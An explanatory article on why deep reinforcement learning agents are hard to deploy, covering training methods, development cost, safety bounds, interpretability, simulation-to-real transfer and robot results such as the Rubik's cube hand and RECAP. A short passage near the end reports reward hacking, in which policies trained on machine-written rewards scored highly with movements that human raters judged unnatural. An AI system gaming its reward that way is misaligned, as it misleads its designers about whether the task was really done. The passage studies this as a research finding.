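# Why deep reinforcement learning agents are hard to deploy: development cost, safety guarantees and interpretability

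## What a deep reinforcement learning agent is, and what deploying one requires

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent is the program that chooses the actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a video game, a robot's body or a patient. The agent acts, receives a reward in the form of a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. It is not given the right action to learn from, whereas an image classifier is trained on photographs labelled with the right answer.

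Deep reinforcement learning became famous through games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks to play seven Atari games from the screen image and the score, with no hand-written knowledge of any game. The networks outperformed every earlier learning method on six games and a human expert on three. Progress outside games has been slower and very uneven. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) grades robot research from level 0, tested only in simulation, through laboratory and field trials to level 5, a commercial product. By 2024, several companies had built learned controllers into four-legged walking robots for work such as industrial inspection. In urban driving, the method had been tested only in simulators and tightly confined field trials.

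Deployment here means the upper end of that scale, where an agent makes decisions in ordinary operation and somebody bears the consequences. The three main obstacles are the cost of developing the agent, the difficulty of guaranteeing how it will behave, and the difficulty of explaining why it acts as it does.

### A small decision process

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

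A delivery robot in a corridor, for example, is either upright or fallen, and at each step it can walk or run. Walking earns 1 point and never makes it fall. Running earns 2 points, but one time in ten the robot falls, which ends the episode (a single attempt at the task from start to finish).

A policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to an action. "Always run" is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … A value function estimates the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action, if the agent follows a given policy.

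With γ = 0.9, "always walk" has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value V of "always run" satisfies V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, where one 0.9 is γ and the other is the probability that the robot stays upright at each step. This gives V of about 10.5, so running is better. With γ = 0.99, walking is better, with a value of 100 against about 18 for running. The designer's choice of γ therefore determines whether the best policy is one that falls over after ten steps on average, even when the corridor, the robot and the rewards stay the same.

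The choice of the discount factor γ matters more than it often appears to. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 at the end of a task. With γ = 0.99, the reward counts as 0.86 if the agent finishes in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, which mildly favours speed. The book also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. Under that interpretation, γ = 0.99 suits an interaction expected to last about a hundred steps, or five seconds for a machine that makes 20 decisions a second.

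### Learning without a model: Q-learning and the policy gradient

The corridor is easy because its probabilities are known and its states fit on one line. When the probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn from experience. Model-free methods do this without learning or using a model that predicts the results of actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides these methods by what they represent. Value-based methods learn a value function and derive the policy from it, whereas policy optimisation adjusts the policy itself.

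Q-learning is the standard value-based method. Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the state that followed. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, so γ max Q(s′, a′) is the best discounted future reward the agent currently expects. The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of it to correct. Each update carries information about future rewards back by one step. Suppose every estimate in the corridor starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The robot runs and stays upright, and Q(upright, run) rises to 1. When it runs again without falling, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, and the estimate moves halfway there, to 1.95.

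A table of such estimates is hopeless for screen images, since almost every image is new. Mnih and colleagues therefore let a network with weights θ compute Q, and trained it to shrink the squared error

( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

where θ⁻ stands for weights from an earlier iteration, which training holds fixed while it adjusts θ. The difficulty is that the target comes from the network's own output, so that it drifts as the network learns. Earlier attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had sometimes diverged altogether. Mnih and colleagues stored the last million frames of play in a memory and trained on random samples from it, which broke up the strong resemblance between consecutive frames. To keep the agent exploring, they had it act at random all the time at first, and one time in ten after the first million frames.

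The policy gradient leaves the policy in the open. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others. "Better than expected" has a precise meaning, the advantage A: the return that followed the action minus what the value function predicted for that state. The weakness of the plain method is that one batch of experience can push the policy too far. The most common remedy is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It maximises

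L(θ) = average of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

The average is over the steps in a batch. The ratio ρ is the probability that the new policy gives to the action taken, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if an action worked well and had a probability of 0.50, raising its probability above 0.60 does not increase the objective any further. Taking the minimum makes the objective pessimistic, so clipping does not reduce the penalty when an update makes a bad action more likely.

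Schulman and colleagues trained each variant three times on each of seven simulated robot tasks, changing the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, each time. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while ε = 0.3 averaged 0.70. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, because on one task, which used a simulated runner, the trained policy did far worse than a random one.

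### Models, and records in place of trials

Model-based methods predict what actions lead to. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) counts a method as model-based if it uses a model, whether known in advance or learned, and also learns a value function or policy. An agent that has learned how its environment responds can practise inside that model and learn more from each real trial, but according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this requires the model to be accurate enough. An agent that trains with PPO in a physics simulator is still model-free, because it collects experience from the simulator as it would from the real world and does not use it to plan ahead.

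Agents also differ in where their experience comes from. In online learning, the agent gathers its own experience by repeatedly acting with its latest policy and learning from the result. PPO discards each batch of experience after a few rounds of updates, while Q-learning can reuse old experience, which makes it "off-policy". In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of past records, such as hospital charts or driving logs, and makes no new trials until training is over.

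Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the need for online interaction one of the biggest obstacles to wider use of reinforcement learning, because collecting data is often expensive and, in driving or healthcare, dangerous. Training on existing records avoids that danger but introduces distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. If the corridor robot's records contain only walking, its network will still estimate a value for running, without any data to support it. If that estimate is too high, Q-learning will select it when taking the maximum, and there will be no trials during training to correct it. Evaluating the finished policy from the same records, called off-policy evaluation, suffers from a similar lack of data.

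### What trial and error costs

Training runs of a billion steps are not unusual in simulation. A physical machine that makes 20 decisions a second would need about 19 months to complete one, without stopping for charging, repairs or falls. A simulator can run thousands of copies of the machine at once. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) cites a controller for a small four-legged robot that took 1.2 billion simulated samples, equal to about four and a half months of experience at that robot's faster control rate. A suitable simulator can produce that many samples in a day.

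Training does not always take that many steps. Smith and colleagues trained the same model of robot to walk from scratch on real ground in about 20,000 steps, or 17 minutes at 20 decisions a second. The simulated training used 60,000 times as many steps, though the comparison is not quite even, because it produced one controller for many terrains while the real robot learned each terrain afresh. Smith and colleagues credit careful set-up more than any new algorithm, so part of the reduction took extra engineering work. They confined each joint to a narrow range, and after early trials on the real robot they changed its default posture because the one that had worked in simulation led to more failures.

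Many systems allow no such shortcut. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) notes that one cycle of action and feedback can take hours in an industrial plant and months in healthcare. Often only one copy of the system exists, and exploratory actions on it have real consequences.

Development cost is everything it takes to produce an agent fit for use. Samples and computing are the visible part, but a team also has to build a simulator, design a reward and tune the agent. The simulator never matches reality exactly, and the resulting loss of performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Reward design can be difficult too. Smith and colleagues report that earlier walking robots needed reward functions with tens of terms. Even on Atari, Mnih and colleagues cut every reward to +1 or −1 to keep training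 stable, which left the agent unable to tell a large gain from a small one. Tuning means repeating the training run with other settings and other seeds, and all of this work takes human time. Development can also continue after deployment. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) names changes in the deployment environment as a central difficulty, since they can force a team to redesign the learning algorithm and deploy it again.

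### Safety guarantees and the rule of three

A safety guarantee is a bound on harm that holds under stated assumptions, which a good average score does not provide. With γ = 0.9, the running robot has the higher value even after its falls are counted, yet it is almost certain to fall within fifty steps.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety requirements into three levels. A hard constraint holds at every step. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. A soft constraint only discourages violations, for instance through a penalty in the reward. The paper places the usual form of constrained learning, which keeps the expected total of some cost below a limit, in the soft level because a low average still allows a rare disaster.

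*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that most research on safe reinforcement learning uses soft constraints because the agent can learn them from experience, without an explicit model of itself or its surroundings. Hard constraints need an accurate model and, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), make the controller more cautious than it would otherwise have to be. A safety guarantee therefore applies only where its assumptions hold. For example, a proof that a robot will not fall may cover a dry floor but not a wet one.

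Without a usable model, the remaining option is testing, and it takes many trials to show that a failure rate is low. If a policy fails with an unknown probability p in each trial, the chance of n independent trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By this result, known as the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence.

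For n = 300, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A policy that fails on average once in a hundred trials would still complete 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time, so 300 clean trials cannot rule out failure rates below about 1%. If the agent then runs 10,000 trials in deployment, the evidence is compatible with up to about 100 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

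Medicine has long used this rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply it, under regulatory requirements, when a trial finds no case of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises two questions about any report of zero events: how thorough were the methods for detecting harm, and how many patients did the researchers follow, and for how long? Both questions apply to learned agents, and the trials must also be independent. Twenty decisions within one second of driving do not count as twenty trials, because they share the same road, weather and traffic. The bound also covers only the policy and conditions that were tested, so three hundred clean runs in a simulator bound the failure rate only in that simulator, and the count restarts at zero when the network is retrained.

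### Interpretability

One way to get a firmer bound is to add a safety filter, a separate component between the policy and the machine that replaces actions that could lead to a forbidden state. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that people may still find such a system hard to trust, because it doesn't explain the filter's interventions or the policy network's decisions.

Interpretability is the ability to predict and explain a policy's actions from its workings. Predicting actions from habit is not enough, because an operator who has watched a robot for a year may predict it well but have no warning of what it will do in a new situation. A plausible explanation after the event is also not enough if nobody could have used it to predict the action. Even small neural networks are hard to interpret. The policies in Schulman and colleagues' tests had two hidden layers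 of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between the layers, and none of those weights represents anything a person would name.

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure interpretability. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine obstacles to real-world use and formally defined all of them except explainability. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) divides simulatability, a notion that most of the field accepts, into how hard it is for a person to work through the computation behind one action and how hard it is to read the whole policy. A policy can be easy in one respect and hard in the other. For example, a deep decision tree gives each action after a handful of yes-or-no questions but may be far too long to read from end to end, and a compact network may then be easier to read as a whole.

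*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and separates methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of events, or a single action. Some methods build a policy that people can read from the start, such as a set of rules. Others explain a finished network, often through distillation, which trains a simpler model to imitate it. The explanation then describes the simpler model and holds for the original network only as far as the two agree.

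How well a distilled policy matches the original network depends on the task. Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and small networks. On simple control problems, the distilled policies almost always performed as well as the originals, and simpler policies did not always perform worse. On simulated robots and Atari games, the average distilled policy performed clearly worse than the original, and no single type of policy gave the best balance of readability and score across tasks.

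## Robots trained in simulation: the Rubik's cube hand and walking machines

In October 2019 OpenAI showed a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube using a policy trained only in simulation (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out each move with the hand's 20 driven joints. During training, the policy earned reward for bringing the cube closer to the next target position, plus 5 points for reaching it, and lost 20 points for dropping the cube.

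The team trained the policy with PPO on 64 graphics processors and 920 computers with 32 processor cores each. Training continued for several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The team kept changing the simulator, the settings and the network during that time, so the total reflects the development of the whole system, not a single training run with a fixed setup.

### Widening the simulator's ranges

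Nobody could measure every property of the hand and the cube. The team therefore used domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics and appearance during training so that the policy tolerates differences from reality. In an earlier project, which taught the same hand to turn a block, OpenAI's engineers had chosen the ranges themselves over months of tuning. For the cube, an algorithm called automatic domain randomisation set them:

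1. Every physical parameter, such as friction or the size of the cube, starts at a single value calibrated on the real hand.
2. The algorithm picks one parameter, fixes it at the edge of its current range, draws the others at random from theirs, and runs the policy.
3. After enough runs at that edge, it averages the number of successful moves. If the average is above an upper threshold, the edge moves outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, the edge moves back.
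4. The policy meanwhile trains on simulations drawn from the current ranges, which grow as it improves.

By the end of training, simulated gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), the width of the cube between 4.9 and 6.6 cm, and its mass between 36 and 158 grams. Gravity is constant in a laboratory, but varying these values forces the policy to infer the physical conditions of each simulation. The network had a memory. In simulation, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When Akkaya and colleagues wiped the memory mid-trial, the policy slowed down again.

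Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. The hand started with a solved cube and had to apply a fixed scramble of 26 quarter turns, which is as hard as solving a cube that needs 26 turns. Almost every real scramble needs fewer, so the full test was close to the worst case. With a cube containing sensors that reported the angle of each face, the best policy completed the scramble in two trials and at least half of it in six. When cameras had to supply the angles, the policy got halfway in two trials and never finished. With only ten trials, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

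It is harder to judge how much the algorithm itself contributed. Akkaya and colleagues made one like-for-like comparison on the cube, training two policies for about two weeks each. The policy with automatic ranges averaged 3.8 successful moves and the one with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8. Neither ever got halfway to solving the cube. The successful solves came only after months of further training at a larger scale.

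### Where the gap comes from

The survey *World Models* (2026) divides the causes of the simulation-to-reality gap into differences in images and differences in dynamics. Rendered images have the wrong lighting, textures and camera noise. For example, when the network that located the cube for OpenAI's hand was trained without randomised images, its error in the cube's orientation was about 4° in simulation and 129° on real photographs. When it was trained with them, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

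Dynamics covers how the machine and its surroundings move. Contact is a large part of it, because simulators use simple approximations of the complicated forces between touching surfaces. The simulated cube, for instance, tended to lock up until the team bevelled the edges of its pieces by 1.4 mm. Friction depends on surfaces that nobody has measured. Motors do not deliver exactly the force the policy specifies, particularly in robots with springs in their joints. Delay adds a further error, since a robot that makes 50 decisions a second and receives its readings 20 milliseconds late always acts on readings from the previous step.

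A high score in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a policy will work on a real robot. On the block-turning task, where the maximum was 50 successes in a row, a policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand. The best policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 46.7 in simulation and 32 on the real hand. The gap can also grow after a policy is finished. OpenAI's original block-turning policy had averaged 18.8 successes, but it averaged 4 when the team ran it again on its modified hand.

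### Ways of narrowing it, and their price

Randomisation makes a policy more robust but somewhat lowers its performance. Suppose the designers of the corridor robot do not know whether its floor will be dry or wet. Running causes a fall 5% of the time on a dry floor and 30% of the time on a wet one. With γ = 0.9, running is worth 13.8 on the dry floor and 5.4 on the wet one, an average of 9.6. Walking is worth 10 on either. A policy that trains on both floors and cannot tell them apart will always walk, and if the real floor is dry, it will score 3.8 points less than it would by running. He and Xu (2026) call this conservatism in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a review of 232 works. Randomisation also slows training. Akkaya and colleagues found that when they fixed the ranges from the start, policies took longer to learn with wider ranges.

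System identification improves the simulator instead. Engineers record how the real machine responds to commands and adjust the simulated one until it responds the same way. Where no simple formula fits, they can train a network on the recordings and put it inside the simulator, as Hwangbo and colleagues did in 2019 for the motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Policies from that simulator worked on the real robot without further training. Some modelling of this kind may be unavoidable. He and Xu describe an earlier four-legged robot whose engineers had to improve the motor model because randomisation alone was insufficient. System identification takes skilled labour and time on the real machine, and hardware changes can make the measurements out of date.

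Teacher-student training is used when the simulator contains facts that the robot cannot observe. A teacher policy first learns with full information, such as the exact shape and friction of the ground. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the robot's recent joint readings, which partly reflect the same information. In the corridor, a student that could detect slipping would run when the floor was dry and walk when it was wet, for an average of 11.9. Lee and colleagues used the method in 2020 to get ANYmal across varied terrain with no real-world training. The method adds a second round of training, and the student still cannot react to a patch of ice before a foot has touched it.

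Most successful systems combine these methods. He and Xu point out that separating the methods' contributions would take matched experiments that remove one method at a time.

### Walking: from days of training to minutes

This approach first reached ordinary use in legged robots, helped by faster training. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier walking controllers that took 12 to 120 hours to train. Most set-ups ran the physics on ordinary processors and the neural network on a GPU, and wasted much of the time copying data between them. Running both on the GPU removes the copying and lets a single GPU simulate thousands of robots. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already reported a simulated humanoid that learned to run in under 20 minutes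 on one GPU.

Rudin and colleagues used this approach to train walking policies for ANYmal, which they then transferred to the real robot. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for slopes, stairs and obstacles. Each simulated robot started on easy terrain, moved to a harder version after crossing it, and dropped back when it covered less than half the distance it should have. Parallelism has a limit, because learning suffered when each robot contributed fewer than 25 consecutive steps, or half a second, to each batch of experience that PPO learns from. The size of a batch is the number of robots times the steps each one takes, so 4,000 robots taking 25 steps each produce 100,000 steps. The 1,500 updates of a full run would then amount to about 35 days of experience for one robot.

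Humanoids have more joints and fall more easily, and heavy randomisation had kept their training times at several hours. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) cut this to 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. They replaced PPO with off-policy methods, which reuse old experience, and tuned them carefully to keep training stable. During training they varied the robot's mass, friction and delays and pushed it every few seconds. They then ran the policies on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

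In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a simulated G1 to follow walking commands over rough ground in 2.5 minutes on one data-centre GPU and 46 seconds on four, excluding start-up and compilation, which can take up to three minutes. Their model-based method learns the robot's dynamics and needs an eighth as many simulator steps as the method of Seo and colleagues. In an early version, every simulated robot added random noise to its actions to explore. After about 45 minutes of training, robots using the policy without noise sank into a crouch and fell in up to 61% of test episodes. Letting half the robots act without noise during training fixed this failure, which a short run would have missed. Bohlinger and Peters had not yet tried their policies on a real robot.

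### Which skills have left the laboratory

Tang and colleagues use a scale that runs from simulation (level 0) to commercial products (level 5). Level 1 means tests in limited laboratory conditions, and level 2 means tests in varied ones. Level 3 is operation in a confined real setting, and level 4 covers diverse settings representative of the job. The grades are approximate because many papers describe only one real-world trial.

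Four-legged walking is at level 5. ANYbotics (the maker of ANYmal), Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have reported using learned controllers in their robots, for uses that include inspection, last-mile delivery and rescue work. Related skills were less mature in 2024, when researchers had demonstrated jumping and recovery from falls only on flat surfaces. Two-legged robots have also worked outside the laboratory. He and Xu describe a policy that enabled the humanoid Digit to walk outdoors with no real-world training. In drone racing, a policy beat human world champions after training in a simulator that engineers had corrected with real flight data. The Rubik's cube hand worked only inside a cage fitted with cameras and a motion-capture system, which puts it at level 1 or 2.

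Walking is easier to train in simulation than handling objects. The simulator mainly has to model the robot's own body, which engineers can measure once and which stays much the same from day to day, while a hand also has to deal with objects that differ in shape, weight and friction. Walking also tolerates more error, since the next step can correct a foot that lands two centimetres off target, but a peg two centimetres from its hole won't go in. And a robot can walk using only the sensors in its joints, as the first four-legged robots with learned controllers did, while handling usually depends on locating the object with cameras. The cube hand completed six half-scrambles with the sensor cube but only two without it, which shows how much that dependence can reduce performance.

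Touch and soft materials are even harder to simulate. According to He and Xu, simulators model touch poorly because it depends on stiff, rapidly changing forces and on surface details too small for the digital model of the robot to include. In a 2018 cloth-handling experiment by Matas and colleagues, a policy trained in simulation succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest task, but only 40% on a diagonal fold and 47% on hanging the cloth up. These comparisons come from separate experiments with different robots, so they support the explanation but don't measure how much each factor matters.

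Skill at handling rigid objects can transfer quite well from simulation to real robots, especially with a little real-world training. James and colleagues trained a grasping policy in simulation that succeeded in 70% of real attempts. Further training on 5,000 real grasps raised this to 91%, comparable to a system trained on 580,000 real grasps.

### AlphaNIST: assembly without hints

In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a standard test board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The board has 20 parts to fit, including pegs, gears, nuts and electrical connectors, some only 4 mm across. The training avoided much of the usual work of reward design. The policy earned 1 point when a part came within a millimetre of its final position and nothing for partial progress, with a small penalty for violent movements.

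Such a sparse reward normally fails because an untrained policy almost never earns it. Zhang and colleagues therefore started episodes from stored situations, some with the part lying loose and others with it half inserted. If the policy has recently succeeded from a given start with frequency p, the training program chooses that start with a probability proportional to a small constant plus √(p(1 − p)). The square root is 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time, so practice concentrates on starts from which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Learning to finish inserting the part then prepares the policy for starts at earlier stages of the task.

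One policy for all 20 parts reached 98.2% success during training and used 410 GPU-hours. Twenty separate policies, one per part, averaged 81.4% and used about 16,100 GPU-hours. The separate policies almost never succeeded with the smallest pegs, rods and nuts, all of which the shared policy learned to handle. More surprisingly, the shared policy's success fell to 17.8% when Zhang and colleagues added the usual hints to the reward, which are extra points for reaching towards the part and for aligning it. They suggest that the hints favour different partial solutions for different shapes. Without hints, the policy found manoeuvres that nobody had specified, such as putting down a peg it had gripped in the middle and picking it up again near one end.

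Zhang and colleagues also trained policies to fit several parts in one episode, in any order, rewarding them only when every part was in place. With ten parts the success rate was 84%, about what one would expect if each part had a 98.3% chance of success.

All of these results come from simulation, with none yet shown on a real robot. The simulated arm stayed within the real model's speed and force limits, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish robustness to errors in perception, delay or the contact model. The policy also received clean measurements of each part's surface. Given how the cube hand fared with cameras and how poorly simulators reproduce fine contact, the 98.2% success rate in simulation is weak evidence of how often the policy would succeed on a physical board.

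### What remains expensive

When training takes minutes, most of the remaining development cost is human work on the simulator and the reward. According to Seo and colleagues, engineers usually train a policy, try it on the robot, find a mismatch, correct the simulator and train again until the policy is reliable. Humanoid rewards often had more than 20 terms, but Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten. AlphaNIST needs hardly any reward design, but it relies on a detailed simulation of the board and arm and on the stored starting situations.

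Language models can now do part of both jobs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems. In the best-known design, Eureka, a language model writes 16 candidate reward functions as code, a simulator trains a policy with each, and the training statistics go back to the language model for another round. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Fast training makes such a search practical. A standard search in a later comparison trains 40 policies, which would take ten hours at 15 minutes each.

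Success in simulation was again a poor predictor of success on real hardware. A four-legged machine trained with a Eureka reward written without regard to the real robot did not move at all on real ground. A successor, DrEureka, also prompts the language model to encourage safe behaviour and to set randomisation ranges. Its best policy walked at 1.83 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the human design. But when the language model set the ranges without limits derived from an initial policy, 15 of 16 sets produced jerky or unsafe movement on the real robot.

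A written reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which a policy earns the reward in a way its designer did not intend. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (Li and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic reward-writing methods under equal budgets and finds that combining a few simple design choices outperforms the published methods it tested. In its results on humanoid walking and crawling, 9 of 67 policies scored above 75% of a reference reward. Human raters judged all nine movements unnatural, so a person still has to watch what the policy does.

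Writing simulators automatically is less mature. *Video2World* (2026) tests whether coding agents, language models that write and run programs, can rebuild a filmed scene as a working simulation in which a robot repeats the task. The best agent succeeded in 25.5% of cases, compared with 58.8% for a reference built with human help and extra information. Code that runs may still be unfit for training. In one test that Li and colleagues describe, an agent's simulated tasks ran without error in nine of ten attempts on each of three robot problems, but none of those attempts produced a successful policy. In another, an adversarial agent searching for flaws found a real defect in about three quarters of 25 machine-written simulations.

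HARBOR, a system of agents that writes the reward, the simulated task and the training scripts, produced policies for four tasks on real robots, with ten trials per task. With three of its simulators, the policies succeeded in four to nine trials per task. With a fourth simulator, they succeeded in at most two, mainly because the agents struggled to find physics settings that gave stable control. PyRUA-DataFarm did better by leaving out trial and error. Its coding agent rebuilds a task in simulation from one recorded episode, at an average cost of $21, and writes a controller whose successful runs serve as examples for another policy to imitate. On five real two-armed tasks, policies trained on these examples succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, against 84 for policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured lighting, the figures fell to 87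 and 46.

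## Robots that practise on real hardware: folding, packing and espresso

A policy that learns on the real robot avoids the simulation-to-reality gap and can practise with cloth, liquids and cardboard, which simulators reproduce badly. But every trial takes real time and usually needs some human attention. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) draws lessons from several years of such work, much of it at Google, and most of the difficulties it lists remain.

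### Resets, wear and detecting success

After each attempt, somebody has to put the objects back where they started, which is called a reset. A person also has to watch the hardware, because exploration wears it out. An untrained robot makes jerky movements that strain its motors, and a walking robot that has not yet learned to balance falls repeatedly. The robot also needs a way to detect whether an attempt succeeded, often from a camera image alone. Ibarz and colleagues point out that hand-building a vision system to compute the reward partly defeats the purpose of learning from images.

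In Google's grasping project, seven robot arms picked objects out of bins around the clock under one human operator, and each arm detected automatically whether it had grasped something. Random movements would rarely have succeeded, so the engineers wrote a crude grasping program, which succeeded in 15–30% of attempts, and used it to collect 200,000 attempts. A policy trained on about 500,000 stored grasps, gathered over several months, succeeded 86% of the time. Another 28,000 grasps made during further training raised this to 96%. This work produced only one skill, and it was unusually convenient to practise because a dropped object usually lands back in the bin. When a robot practises folding, somebody has to unfold the shirt before it can be folded again.

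Starting from human demonstrations avoids most of the blind exploration. In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce the actions of a person steering the robot by remote control. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a small mistake takes the robot into a situation the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes a bigger one. They add that if reinforcement learning then begins with a lot of random exploration, it can quickly erase what the network learned from the demonstrations. The newer methods all start from demonstrations and try to improve on them without losing the learned behaviour.

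### How RECAP works

The robotics company Physical Intelligence developed RECAP to improve a vision-language-action model, a large network, pretrained on images, text and robot data, that outputs robot actions. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a paper that shares its title with the trained model, describe the method. The network has about five billion parameters. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as a request for an espresso, and sends 50 commands a second to a pair of robot arms. Training proceeds as follows:

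1. The policy network trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and many kinds of robot. A smaller network learns a value function from the same records, predicting how many steps remain until the task succeeds.
2. The policy trains further on demonstrations of one task, such as folding laundry.
3. The robot attempts that task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot goes wrong and shows it how to recover.
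4. The value function trains on the new attempts and gives every recorded action an advantage.
5. The training program attaches a text label to each action, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to reproduce all the actions, good and bad, given their labels.
6. In use, the label is always "Advantage: positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that went with good progress.

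Steps 3 to 5 can repeat. Each round restarts from the pretrained networks and uses all the data collected so far, because continuing from the previous round's networks risked drift.

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at a successful finish and a large penalty for failure, so the value of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second:

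A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 steps to a folded shirt. If it predicts 900 one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the forecast. If the robot instead crumples the shirt and the prediction rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150. The method can therefore trace a late failure to an early mistake. For example, a bad grip on the espresso machine's filter holder raises the predicted number of steps at once, even though the robot doesn't fail until it tries to insert the holder.

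Amin and colleagues chose a non-zero cut-off between the two labels, usually so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, only about 10% did. Human corrections count as positive whatever the value function predicts, which assumes that the operator corrects well.

RECAP is model-free because no part of it predicts how a shirt or a cup will move. It amounts to offline reinforcement learning in rounds, with a new batch of real attempts collected between rounds.

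### Results by task

Amin and colleagues measured the success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares the final policy with the one that learned the task only from demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Practice on the robot | Throughput | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Up 50% | Above 90% |
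| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90% |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Above 90% |
| Assembling, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Two rounds, each with 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | About doubled | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

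On varied laundry and espresso, the failure rate fell by about half. Throughput on the box task dropped after the first round but rose in the second. A separate test targeted one fault, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. From a starting position that often caused this fault, the robot reached a 97% success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts.

The policy also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, according to the paper. Physical Intelligence's own announcement, *π*0.6* (2025), gives the hours as 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours. It also describes the robot folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and assembling 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs show that the hardware and the policy can keep working, but we can't calculate a failure rate for the espresso run without a count of failed drinks.

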